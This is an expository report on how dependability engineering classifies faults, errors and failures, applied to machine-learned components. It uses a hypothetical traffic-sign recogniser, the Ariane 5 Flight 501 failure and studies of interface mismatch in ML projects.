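# Classifying faults in machine-learned components and the software that deploys them

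## How dependability engineering defines and sorts faults

Dependability engineering is the part of computing that studies how systems fail and how engineers can justify the trust people place in them. It developed around systems whose failures can lose money or kill people, such as aircraft, telephone exchanges, cash dispensers and radiation therapy machines. One of its basic tools is a classification of faults, the causes of failure. A *development fault* enters a system while people build or modify it, whereas an *interaction fault* comes from outside the system during use. Engineers distinguish the two because they require different protection. Testing before release may find a bug in a program, but it cannot stop a bad input from arriving after release.

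Engineers developed these classes for hardware that wears out and programs that people write. Many systems now also contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Training sets the component's *weights*, often millions of numbers that no person chose. The existing classes may not work for problems with the weights, the training process, or the ordinary software that uses the weights.

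### Origins of the scheme

The vocabulary of dependability engineering goes back to 1980, when a technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society and a working group of the International Federation for Information Processing set up a joint committee on terminology. Seven position papers followed in 1982, and Jean-Claude Laprie published a synthesis in 1985. A 1992 book gave the definitions in five languages and added malicious faults. *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016) reproduces the classification Laprie used in the 1990s, which uses five viewpoints and 17 classes.

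*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) expanded this to eight viewpoints and 31 classes. One addition was a criterion of competence, which separated faults caused by someone's lack of skill for the job from accidental faults.

The 2004 taxonomy has aged well. When a correspondent on a system safety mailing list asked whether it was still useful or whether a better one had replaced it, Ladkin (2015), in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, said it was still useful. The only possible improvement he offered was the vocabulary of IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, and he put a smiley after the word "improved". Writers on new technology still start from the same chain of concepts. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) does so for programs that run on a blockchain, though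 it narrows "fault" to an internal defect. This definition excludes attacks from outside and, with them, half of the 2004 scheme.

### A traffic-sign recogniser

A simple traffic-sign recogniser, invented but typical, can illustrate the definitions. A camera behind the windscreen photographs the road, and a piece of code crops each picture and scales it to the size that a neural network expects. The network, which is the learned component, assigns the picture to one of several dozen sign types and attaches a score. Another piece of code discards readings with low scores, and the dashboard shows any remaining reading as the current speed limit.

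The *training pipeline* is the data, code, tools and hardware that produce the weights. For the recogniser this means some tens of thousands of labelled photographs of signs, a training program, the libraries it calls and the processors it runs on. The *deployment wrapper* is everything between the weights and the user. It includes the cropping code and the score filter, and also two parts that the driver never hears about: a numerical conversion that stores the weights in a shorter format to fit the car's chip, and the runtime, which is the program that executes the network. (In a chatbot the wrapper would also hold the prompts and the connections to outside tools. The recogniser has neither.)

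*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) uses faults from a collection called defect4ML. One is an ordinary mistake in a real traffic sign classifier, a 12-layer network that trains on 27,839 pictures from the German data set GTSRB. The network uses the wrong activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input. This fault belongs to the training pipeline because a line in the code that defines the network sets the activation function.

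### From fault to failure

Avizienis and colleagues define a *system* as an entity that interacts with other entities, which may be hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities are its *environment*, and the *system boundary* separates the two. A system consists of components, each itself a system, down to the level where any further structure is impossible to see or not of interest. The *function* of a system is what it is meant to do, and the *specification* describes that function. The *service* is the system's behaviour as its user perceives it, and the user may be another machine.

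Three more definitions rest on these:

- A *failure* is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service.
- An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure.
- A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error".

The adjectives in the last definition matter because every cause has causes of its own. A bad line of code may be the work of a programmer who was tired because of a deadline, which was itself set by a budget. Slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, include the phrase "facility for stopping recursion". Investigators have to stop somewhere, and they call the cause at which they stop the fault, so identifying a fault is partly a finding of fact and partly a decision.

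Suppose the recogniser's camera delivers smaller pictures at night than by day. The cropping code's specification requires it to handle both sizes, but the programmer forgot the night format and hard-coded the daytime row length. By day, the fault is present but causes no errors. Avizienis and colleagues call such a fault *dormant*.

At dusk the camera switches to small pictures. The first one is the *activation pattern*, the input that turns the dormant fault into an active one. The code reads the picture's rows at the wrong length and stores a slanted, scrambled image in memory. This image is the error, and the driver has not noticed it yet because it is still in the recogniser's internal state and has not reached the dashboard.

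The error then *propagates*. One wrong value in the cropping code produces others, and the scrambled image passes to the network, which returns "80" with a high score for a sign that reads 30. The score filter accepts this result. The recogniser fails when "80" appears on the dashboard, because the service it delivers is then no longer correct.

None of these steps is inevitable. If there is no sign in the picture, the next frame overwrites the scrambled image and the error disappears without consequence. If the filter requires the same reading from several frames in a row, and the scrambled frames each yield a different number, no false reading reaches the driver. Avizienis and colleagues say the outcome depends on how the system behaves, since it may never use the bad part of its state, and on how much redundancy it has. Some of that redundancy is accidental, because it is hard to build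 a system without any. In the morning the pictures grow large again and the fault becomes dormant. Most internal faults switch between active and dormant many times.

The night-format bug is a *solid* fault in the taxonomy, because anyone who feeds the code a small picture will reproduce it. Most of the development faults that remain in large programs after testing are *elusive*. They depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, and testers may be unable to reproduce them. Elusiveness affects classification as well as repair, because an elusive programming fault can look just like a temporary hardware disturbance from the outside. Avizienis and colleagues group the two as intermittent faults.

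So far the system boundary has enclosed the whole recogniser. If we draw it around the network alone, the same events are classified differently. The cropping code is now part of the environment. It should give the network a correctly scaled picture but delivers a scrambled one, so the cropping code has failed. For the network, the scrambled picture is an external fault, because it arrives from outside during use. In general, when an error reaches the interface of component A, the service that A gives to component B becomes incorrect, and A's failure is an external fault for B.

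The University of Pisa's lecture slides *Dependable and secure computing* (2020) give an example from a power plant. A sensor that measures the speed of a turbine breaks and reports that the turbine has stopped. This is a failure of the sensor, and the incorrect data is a fault for the control system, which sends more steam than the turbine needs. The turbine overspeeds, and a safety mechanism shuts it down. A failure of the recogniser can spread in the same way. If the car has a speed assistant that relies on the dashboard reading, the false "80" is an external fault to the assistant. A fault can therefore be called internal or external only once somebody has drawn the system boundary, and two analysts who draw it in different places can classify the same event differently and both be right.

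### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

Avizienis and colleagues sort every fault by eight questions, each with two answers. The explanations in the table follow another set of slides, the University of Pisa's *Threats to dependability*, which explains both answers to each question.

| Viewpoint | Values | What decides between them |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development / operational | Whether the fault arises in development or maintenance, or while the system delivers service |
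| System boundaries | internal / external | Whether the fault originates inside the boundary or outside it |
| Phenomenological cause | natural / human-made | Whether people took part, by action or omission |
| Dimension | hardware / software | Which of the two the fault affects; "software" covers both programs and data |
| Objective | malicious / nonmalicious | Whether somebody meant to harm the system |
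| Intent | deliberate / nondeliberate | Whether the fault results from a decision or from a slip that nobody noticed |
| Capability | accidental / incompetence | Whether the people or the organisation had the skill for the job |
| Persistence | permanent / transient | Whether the fault stays until somebody removes it or goes away by itself |

Eight questions with two possible answers each would give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Avizienis and colleagues keep 31 as likely, because many of the questions do not apply to many of the faults. For example, questions about objective, intent and competence are irrelevant to a lightning strike, which affects hardware. An attack is deliberate by definition, and the attacker's competence is not considered.

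The count of 31 fault classes can be reconstructed from the tree diagram in the slides of Avizienis and colleagues, which has 11 development classes, four natural operational classes and 16 human-made operational classes. All development faults in the tree are internal and permanent. Ten of their classes are human-made, with one malicious class and four nonmalicious ones (deliberate or not, accidental or incompetent) for each of software and hardware. The eleventh is production defects in hardware, the only natural development faults. Natural operational faults are internal or external and permanent or transient, which gives four classes. Human-made operational faults are all external. Four of their classes are malicious (software or hardware, permanent or transient) and 12 are nonmalicious. Combining dimension, intent, capability and persistence would give 16 nonmalicious classes, but the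 tree keeps only three from each set of four, both transient combinations and one of the permanent ones.

Which combinations count as "likely" is a judgement, and the paper states that others might identify more. A fault that fits none of the 31 classes may therefore show that the list of classes is too short, but it does not prove that the eight questions are wrong.

The tree and the text differ slightly on natural faults. In the text, the questions of objective, intent and capability do not apply to them, but the tree labels them nonmalicious, nondeliberate and accidental. This difference probably explains why the 2004 list of nonmalicious faults includes natural ones such as cosmic rays, and why the corresponding list in the 2020 slides from the University of Pisa leaves them out.

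### Development, physical and interaction faults

Because 31 classes are too many for everyday use, Avizienis and colleagues gather them into three groups. *Development faults* are all those that arise during development, *physical faults* are all those that affect hardware, and *interaction faults* are all external faults. They number the classes from 1 to 31, and their remarks on individual numbers imply that development faults are classes 1 to 11, physical faults 6 to 23 and interaction faults 14 to 31. The tree has 31 end points, and the values along its rows fit these ranges.

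| Classes | Contents | Development | Physical | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Software flaws and malicious code from development | yes | | |
| 6–11 | Hardware faults from development, production defects included | yes | yes | |
| 12–13 | Natural deterioration of hardware inside the system | | yes | |
| 14–23 | Interference with hardware from outside, by nature or by people | | yes | yes |
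| 24–31 | Attacks through software, viruses, wrong inputs and similar faults | | | yes |

The groupings partially overlap. In the table, physical faults share six classes with development faults and ten with interaction faults. Development and interaction faults share none, because every development fault in the scheme is internal and every interaction fault is external.

Fault classes 12 and 13 are neither development faults nor interaction faults. If a column of the recogniser's camera sensor fails because the hardware has worn out, no developer put the fault there and nothing came in from outside. A sorting exercise that offers only "development" and "interaction" as choices has no place for such a fault.

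The slides of Avizienis and colleagues give rough shares of failures due to nonmalicious faults. In computer systems such as back-end servers and telephone switches, development faults account for about 60 per cent, human-made interaction faults for about 20, and internal and external physical faults for about 10 each. In larger controlled systems, such as commercial aircraft, human-made interaction faults account for 40 to 50 per cent and development faults for 15 to 20. These figures are more than twenty years old. A footnote adds that investigators can often trace the root causes of human-made interaction faults to development faults. A single accident can therefore easily involve both groups, even though they share no fault classes. For example, an operator may press the wrong button because a designer put it next to the right one.

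In a later set of slides, *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie further revised the scheme by separating the viewpoints that concern a fault's origin from those that concern how it shows itself. Classifying faults by origin alone leaves only 11 classes. The three groupings did not change.

### Vulnerabilities and exploits

Avizienis and colleagues illustrate their classes with two faults from computer security. The first is an unchecked buffer, an area of memory that accepts input whose length the program doesn't check. The second is an exploit, a script that an intruder runs to send the buffer too much input and so gain control of the machine.

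The buffer is a development fault that is internal, human-made, software, nonmalicious, nondeliberate and permanent. It belongs to class 1 or 2, depending on whether the programmer slipped or lacked the skill. The use of the exploit is an interaction fault that is operational, external, human-made, software and malicious, which puts it in class 24 or 25. The two faults have different authors, occur at different times and lie on different sides of the system boundary, and in this case the failure requires both. The question of whether it was a development fault or an interaction fault has no single answer here, because there are two faults to classify.

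The unchecked buffer is a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. The concept also applies outside security. Avizienis and colleagues compare an intrusion with electromagnetic interference that enters an unshielded device, where the missing shield is the vulnerability. A vulnerability may also be deliberate without being malicious, as when a manufacturer leaves out a protection to save money or make the product easier to use. If the programmer had left the buffer unchecked on purpose, for speed, the same line of code would fall in class 3 or 4.

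It is less clear how strictly an external fault needs a vulnerability. Under the paper's basic definitions, an external fault can cause an error only if a vulnerability is already present, but in its discussion of interaction faults, a vulnerability is described as "usually" needed. The strict version implies that whenever an external fault causes an error, the system already contained an internal fault, which not everyone will accept. This is easy to accept for a buffer overflow. But if a device fails in a solar flare far beyond anything in its specification, the strict version requires counting the lack of still heavier shielding as a fault.

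### Configuration, maintenance and specification

A *configuration fault* is a wrong parameter setting made during use. Avizienis and colleagues class it as an operational fault, though the idea is older than their paper. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) describes a related scheme that counts bad parameter settings and poorly chosen passwords as interaction faults. If a garage sets the recogniser to miles per hour in a country that uses kilometres, the fault is operational, external and human-made, because the garage is part of the system's environment and makes the setting during use. If the manufacturer's own engineer had entered the same wrong value as the factory default, it would be a development fault. The value in memory is the same in both cases, so the classification depends on who set it and when.

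This fits a little awkwardly with another rule of the taxonomy. Avizienis and colleagues use "maintenance" for every modification of a system during its use phase, including repairs and improvements, and they treat maintenance as a development process. If the manufacturer sends an update to cars that have been on the road for a year, and the new cropping code contains a bug, the bug is a development fault even though it was introduced during the use phase. But they count *reconfiguration faults*, which are wrong settings that somebody makes during such an upgrade while the system keeps running, as operational, so one technician can introduce both kinds of fault during the same upgrade.

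The paper gives no explicit test for distinguishing development from use. One workable reading is that changing what the system consists of is development, while choosing a value that the finished system leaves open is use. New weights would then count as development, and a new threshold for the score filter as configuration during use, provided the design offers the threshold as a setting.

The taxonomy also has no separate class for a human-made fault that arises in operation and then stays inside the system. It classifies such a fault by where it came from. Once the garage has left, for example, the wrong setting stays in the recogniser's memory, inside the system boundary, where it may open the way for further faults. It therefore behaves like a vulnerability, and the taxonomy does allow vulnerabilities to be operational faults. But the only internal operational faults among its 31 classes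 are natural ones, the deterioration in classes 12 and 13.

A *specification fault* is a specification that does not adequately describe what the system is meant to do. The concept exists because Avizienis and colleagues measure failure against the function of a system and not against the document that describes the function. Suppose that the recogniser's specification lists every painted sign in the country and forgets the illuminated signs above the motorway. The recogniser meets its specification to the letter, and the driver sees a limit that no longer applies. This is a failure, and its cause lies in the specification. (Trouble can also arise where two parts each meet their own specification but make conflicting assumptions about each other, an interface mismatch.)

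A drawback of this definition is that it leaves failures open to dispute. People may recognise that something went wrong only from the consequences, and then have to argue about what the system was for. The paper acknowledges that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Judging failures only against the written specification would be worse, because a manufacturer could then rule out any failure by omitting the relevant requirement.

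A specification can also be too strict. The Advanced Automation System, which was meant to replace the ageing air traffic control computers of the United States, initially had a limit of three seconds of complete outage per year. The 1994 contract changed this to five minutes. Avizienis and colleagues classify the unjustified choice of very high requirements as a fault, since it raises costs and can cause a project to fail. This project failed and wasted 1.5 billion dollars, though they also blame a lack of organisational competence.

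They give specification faults no class numbers, but these faults fit best among the development faults because people write specifications during development. Laprie separates the two in a later table of the changes a system must withstand, listing specification faults under functional change and development faults under technological change.

### Conflicting vocabularies

Some writers use these words in a different order. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that "failure", "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across standards. She follows the international vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017). By her account, it defines an error as either an erroneous state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of an error in software.

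In the night-format bug, both 24765 and the 2004 taxonomy would call the bad line of code the fault and the wrong number on the dashboard the failure, but they define "error" differently. In 24765 the error is the programmer's lapse, which comes before the fault, whereas in the 2004 taxonomy it is the scrambled image in memory, which comes after the fault. Because 24765 also allows "error" to mean an erroneous state, an error can come before or after the fault even within that standard.

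Other standards follow the 2004 order. *ISO term 기준 결함->에러->고장*, a Korean course page that collects official definitions, quotes ISO/IEC 15026-1, a standard on systems and software assurance, which defines a fault as a defect that could result in an error once something activates it. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary leaves out the error step. Its Electropedia entry *software failure* (2015) defines a software failure as the manifestation of a dormant software fault. The failure will recur until somebody removes the fault.

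From here on, this report uses the terminology of Avizienis and colleagues. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a bad state, and a failure is the event that the user experiences. A *mistake* is the human lapse that introduces a fault.

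## Interface mismatch between parts that each meet their specification

An *interface mismatch* is a conflict between what one part assumes about another and what the other provides. A part's assumptions are the conditions it needs to work, whether or not anybody wrote them down. Each part may meet its own specification, and the fault exists only once the parts are joined, so an inspector who examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

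### Pixel values from 0 to 255

Suppose the camera in the traffic-sign recogniser gives each pixel's brightness as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The cropping code passes these values on unchanged, as its specification requires. The network's developers divided every value by 255 before training, so the network learned from numbers between 0 and 1, and it is specified to reach a certain accuracy on pictures in that format. No document assigns anyone the job of dividing by 255 in the car.

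The recogniser does not crash, because 153 is as valid a number as 0.6. But the arithmetic goes wrong. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and then adds a constant called the bias. In many networks it passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.8 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.2. Two pixels with brightness 153 and 204 should reach it as 0.6 and 0.8, which gives

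0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = −0.12

and the neuron passes on zero. Without the division, the total is

0.8 × 153 − 0.5 × 204 − 0.2 = 20.2

and the neuron passes on 20.2. At the scale used in training, the bias was large enough to hold the total below zero. At the new scale it hardly counts.

The mismatch also distorts the scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network has no biases. The mismatch then multiplies all its raw outputs by 255, so the sign type with the highest output stays the same. But many networks turn raw outputs into scores with a formula called softmax, which depends on the differences between them. If only two sign types are in contention and their raw outputs are 2.0 and 1.9, the first gets a score of 1/(1 + e^−0.1), about 52 per cent, and the score filter discards the reading. Multiplying the outputs by 255 raises the difference to 25.5 and the score to above 99.999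 per cent, so the filter accepts the doubtful reading.

### Four faults with the same symptom

At least four different faults could cause a network to receive values from 0 to 255, so this symptom alone does not prove an interface mismatch.

| Why the network receives 0 to 255 | What departs from its specification | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The cropping code's specification requires the division, and the programmer forgot it | The cropping code | Component bug |
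| A mechanic loads a test picture through a diagnostic port whose manual demands values from 0 to 1 | The picture | Wrong input |
| The finished recogniser has a setting for the divisor, and a garage sets it to 1 | The setting | Configuration fault |
| One specification says to pass values on unchanged, the other demands values from 0 to 1 | Nothing | Interface mismatch |

A bug, a wrong input or a wrong setting can be found by comparing it with a written requirement, but finding an interface mismatch requires comparing two specifications with each other.

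A flaw in a configuration file can be a development fault. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an updated configuration file with a flaw that caused outages on 8.5 million Windows systems. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, paraphrases the company's first analysis as saying that it had validated its code in February and had released only data that night. No customer chose a wrong setting. The supplier introduced the flaw by modifying its product while customers were using it, and such maintenance counts as development.

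### One mismatch, two classes

Avizienis and colleagues do not discuss a class called interface mismatch, but they come close. Their specification faults include unwarranted assumptions and inconsistencies, and they warn that off-the-shelf components may have incomplete or incorrect specifications. In the pixel example, however, each specification describes its own part adequately. One could fairly blame the specification of the whole recogniser for not assigning the division to either part, but that is a judgement about the whole recogniser rather than about either part.

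An analyst therefore has to classify the mismatch with the general questions about phase and boundary. The answers lead to an argument in four steps:

1. By definition, an interaction fault comes from outside during use, and a development fault arises inside the system while people build it.
2. For the network alone, the pixel values come from outside and arrive during use, so the mismatch is an interaction fault.
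3. For the assembled recogniser, the camera, the cropping code and the network are all inside. The division has been missing since engineers joined them, so the mismatch is a development fault.
4. The taxonomy treats every component as a system in its own right, and it does not prefer one boundary to the other.

It follows that the class of the mismatch depends on the boundary that the analyst chooses.

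The second step is the most open to doubt, because an external fault is usually the failure of another component, and the cropping code has not failed, since it meets its specification. But Avizienis and colleagues define interaction faults by their source, which is any element of the use environment that interacts with the system, and they do not require that element to have failed. If every external fault needs a vulnerability, the network must also contain one, presumably the lack of a check on the range of its inputs. There are then two faults, as with the unchecked buffer and the exploit, and the missing check is a development fault even when the network is considered on its own.

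The phase changes along with the boundary because each component has its own life cycle. Avizienis and colleagues end the development phase at the decision that the system has passed all its acceptance tests. The network passed that point when its developers delivered it, so the day the engineers joined the parts falls in its use phase, with the integration engineers as its users. The same day falls in the recogniser's development phase, because the car manufacturer still has months of development left.

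A sceptic will object that such a taxonomy does not distinguish the faults themselves. If an analyst can turn a development fault into an interaction fault by moving the system boundary, the class depends on the analyst's choice and not on a property of the fault. Worse, every supplier can draw the boundary around its own product and report that the fault came from outside.

The classes do separate faults once the analyst has fixed the boundary and the phase. Similarly, whether a town lies upstream depends on a reference point, but there is only one right answer once that point is given. Both classifications of the mismatch are useful, because each suggests a different protection. The developers of the network can make it reject any picture with values above 1, which guards against this and many other external causes. The car manufacturer can add the division and test the assembled recogniser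 with real camera pictures. The worry about suppliers is still justified. A finding of "interaction fault" is incomplete until the report also names the system, and the parties to a contract would do well to agree on the boundary before anything goes wrong.

### A format change after acceptance

Suppose the original camera did the division itself and delivered values from 0 to 1. The recogniser passes its acceptance tests, and after it has been on the road for a year, the camera supplier issues new firmware that delivers values from 0 to 255. The network receives the same wrong numbers as before, but the fault's classification changes for one of the three possible boundaries.

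| System under discussion | Division missing at acceptance | Camera format changes after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The network alone | Interaction fault | Interaction fault |
| The recogniser's software, without the camera | Development fault | Interaction fault |
| The whole recogniser, with the camera | Development fault | Development fault, introduced in maintenance |

If the system boundary includes only the software, the camera is part of the use environment, and Avizienis and colleagues call it a provider. In the original story the engineers built the software wrongly for a camera they already had, whereas in the new one they built it correctly and the environment changed afterwards. If the boundary also includes the camera, the firmware update modifies the system, and the rule that maintenance is development applies.

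The new firmware has a bug if the camera's specification guaranteed values from 0 to 1. If the specification gave no range, the firmware still meets it, but the recogniser fails anyway. Shaw retells a similar case from a talk by an engineer named Binns, whose software measures wafers in a semiconductor factory. His component collected some data for internal use only. When the manufacturing process changed, he changed the data too, and other teams complained because their programs had come to depend on this unpublished data. Where the other programs compensated for a bug, fixing it made them overcompensate, so removing a development fault from one component created an external fault for the next.

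### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the cause to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movements and sends the measurements to the main computer. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

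One function of that software aligns the unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality. During the flight, the function computed a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value exceeded the maximum, so the conversion raised an exception and the unit shut down.

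After the shutdown, a second conflict led to the loss of the rocket. The stopped unit sent a diagnostic bit pattern to the main computer, which processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

The argument about boundaries applies fairly well here. If the system is the inertial reference system alone, the velocity was an interaction fault because it came from outside during use, and the unprotected conversion was the vulnerability. This reading is awkward because the analyst must call the flight path a fault even though the rocket was flying as its designers intended. If the system is the whole rocket, the conflict was a development fault, because both sides of it were inside the rocket and people created it when they reused the unit without checking it against the new trajectory. The Inquiry Board also placed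 the cause in development, in "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system".

The unit's design was partly at fault. Its designers had found seven variables at risk in such conversions and protected only four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board calls that reasoning faulty for the horizontal value. But on Ariane 4 that value could not reach the limit, and the unit did not fail this way. The supplier was also following its specification when it made the processor stop after any exception. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. In the 2004 taxonomy, that omission was a deliberate, nonmalicious fault (class 3 or 4), whereas the forgotten division by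 255 was an oversight (class 1 or 2).

Le Lann objected to the emphasis on software. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) treats the accident as a case study in system engineering. In his conference paper *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997), he summarizes the board's conclusion as poor software engineering practice and uses the board's own account of the events to infer what he considers the real causes. The disagreement may well be partly about whether to assess the unit or the rocket.

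According to the board, engineers could have exposed the conflict by testing the unit on its own with simulated signals that matched the predicted flight. Nobody ran such a test, mainly because the unit's specification did not contain the trajectory. Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the conflict, but in 1992 the project decided to replace the two real units in those simulations with software models. The board accepts the technical reasons for this decision but considers it a risk to have treated the unit as proven by its separate qualification or its service on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure by running the unit's software with the actual trajectory.

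The accident also shows that the class of a fault affects which protection works. Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, and the backup had stopped a fraction of a second before the active unit, for the same reason. Avizienis and colleagues explain that identical channels can protect against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. The channels need separate designs to protect against a reproducible development fault. The Ariane programme had prepared for random hardware failures by shutting down a faulty unit and switching to its twin, which makes sense for such failures, but in this accident the rule shut down two units that had no hardware fault.

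### Architectural mismatch

A year before the Ariane accident, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) named a wider version of the problem in *Architectural Mismatch*. At Carnegie Mellon University they were building Aesop, a program that generates design tools for software architects, and wanted to assemble most of its infrastructure from four existing packages: a database, a toolkit for graphical interfaces, a mechanism for broadcasting events between tools, and a generator for remote procedure calls (which let one program run a procedure in another). They chose packages that several other projects had used successfully and whose source code they had. They estimated six months and one person-year of work.

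It took two years and nearly five person-years. The result was huge and slow, and a minimal version needed about three minutes to start. The team put almost all of its difficulties down to conflicting assumptions that the packages made about the system around them. They sort these assumptions into four categories:

- the nature of the components, including which of them controls the order of events
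- the nature of the connections between components
- the overall structure of the system
- the process of building it

The conflict over control was among the most serious. Three of the packages contained an event loop, which is code that waits for the next event and decides what to run in response. Each loop works well as the only one in a program, but these three were incompatible. The team had to take apart and rewrite the graphical toolkit's loop so that it also checked for events from the broadcasting package. The database caused a different conflict. It blocked any simultaneous access by two tools, but Aesop's tools were meant to cooperate, so the team wrote its own transaction manager.

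The component view fits this case less well than the pixel example. Two event loops compete for the same job, whereas in the pixel example a provider passes a wrong value to a user. Each loop is an external disturbance to the other, so the component view gives two classifications and no reason to prefer either. The packages were already in their use phase, with the Aesop team as their users, but Aesop itself was still in development when it turned out to be late and slow. In the 2004 taxonomy this is a partial development failure, a term that covers budget or schedule overruns and systems that perform worse than required. The assembled Aesop is therefore straightforward to classify, with the mismatches as development faults that led to a development failure.

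Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom's first *Architectural Mismatch* article (1995) treated mismatch as a problem that arises before a system goes into service. Their second (2009) corrected this. Systems increasingly reconfigure themselves while they run, and standards and frameworks change around them, so engineers also have to avoid, detect and repair mismatches during operation, which is substantially harder. The camera supplier's new firmware is a small example.

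### Mismatches in machine-learning projects

Machine learning adds an organisational reason for such conflicts, because different people usually build the model, integrate it into a product and run it. Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) collected examples for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon. *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* defines a machine-learning mismatch as a problem with a negative consequence that arises because data scientists, software engineers or operations staff make incorrect assumptions about parts of the system.

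Between November 2019 and July 2020 they interviewed 20 practitioners, all of whom had experience with models in operation. Two researchers independently judged each passage of the transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. They found 140 mismatches. Each involved up to three pieces of information that nobody had communicated, for a total of 232 instances.

| What the missing information concerned | Share of the 232 instances | Most frequent gap, with its share of the category |
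|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and data; specifications and programming interfaces (17% each) |
| Operational environment | 16% | Runtime metrics, logs and user feedback (54%) |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | Origin, time frame and distribution of the data (48%) |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages, tools and libraries (45%) |
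| Operational data | 8% | Statistics of the data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | Steps that prepare the data for training (62%) |

The model unsurprisingly ranks first, since it is the main thing that data scientists hand over to software engineers. The forgotten division by 255 would belong to the last category, as an undocumented step in preparing the training data, but it could equally count as missing information about the format and meaning of the operational data. All 31 respondents to a follow-up survey rated that item important or very important, yet the interviews had produced only three examples of it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that many teams already know the format because they derive their raw data from operational data.

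These percentages describe gaps in communication, not failure rates. The researchers excluded problems that sharing information could not have solved or that arose within a single discipline, so the results cannot show how many faults better communication would prevent. The researchers interviewed existing contacts, mostly data scientists, and about half of the survey responses came from these same people, so the survey is a weak check on the interviews. The task and purpose category also covers problems other than interface mismatches. For example, a data scientist who receives data without a clear goal faces what this report calls a specification fault, though the parts of the resulting system may fit together perfectly.

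To detect such mismatches, Lewis and colleagues planned machine-readable descriptors, files in a standard format (JSON Schema) that list the attributes of the model, the data and the environments. A program can then check for each mismatch by evaluating a formula over those attributes. For the recogniser, one descriptor would give the range of the training pixels as 0 to 1 and another the range of the camera's pixels as 0 to 255. A tool that requires the two ranges to be equal would report the conflict before the car left the factory. The researchers also sketched a tool for the use phase, which compares the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data by a chi-square test, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. This tool could detect the effect of the camera supplier's new firmware a year later.

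Descriptors can only help with assumptions somebody thinks to declare. Binns's colleagues relied on data he had never published, and no descriptor of his component would have listed it. On Ariane 5, the partners knew that the trajectory existed and deliberately left it out. The Inquiry Board recommended that the project identify all implicit assumptions in the flight software about the values that equipment supplies, and check them against the restrictions on that equipment's use. If a descriptor had contained an empty field for the expected horizontal velocity, the reviewers could at least have asked about it.

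## Whether a set of learned weights can contain a fault

A network can misclassify an image even when its input has been prepared correctly. Suppose the traffic-sign recogniser has no interface mismatch, no bug in its cropping code and no worn-out hardware. The car passes a 30 sign with some snow on it, the network receives a correctly scaled picture, and the dashboard shows "80". The wrong display is the failure, and the wrong score inside the network is the error that led to it. Some researchers and engineers place the fault behind such an error in the weights, others place it in the training pipeline or the specification, and some deny that there is a fault.

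### Four answers

Weights that cause a recogniser to misread snowy signs fit almost every part of the definition of a development fault. The taxonomy counts data as software, and weights are data. They are inside the recogniser, training set them before release, and they stay the same until somebody replaces them. The fault is solid, because the recogniser will normally misread the same picture every time. The snowy sign is the activation pattern, so the fault is dormant in summer. However, a reviewer cannot check a single weight the way they can check a line of cropping code against its requirement, because no document specifies what the weight should be.

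Many researchers look for the fault in the training pipeline rather than in the weights. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) attributes faults to flawed algorithms, model design or data quality, and *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) traces bugs to the program code, the framework it uses or the data. In this view, the weights resemble a compiler's machine code. If a programmer writes the wrong formula, the machine code contains it too, but the programmer corrects the source. Likewise, if somebody labelled snow-covered 30 speed-limit signs as 80, the labels need correcting.

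These two answers are compatible. The car contains only the weights, while the wrong labels stay on the manufacturer's computers, so one investigator can stop at the weights and another can trace the error back to the labels. But training differs from compiling in that a working compiler preserves the meaning of its source, whereas a bug-free training program given correct labels can still produce weights that misclassify a sign.

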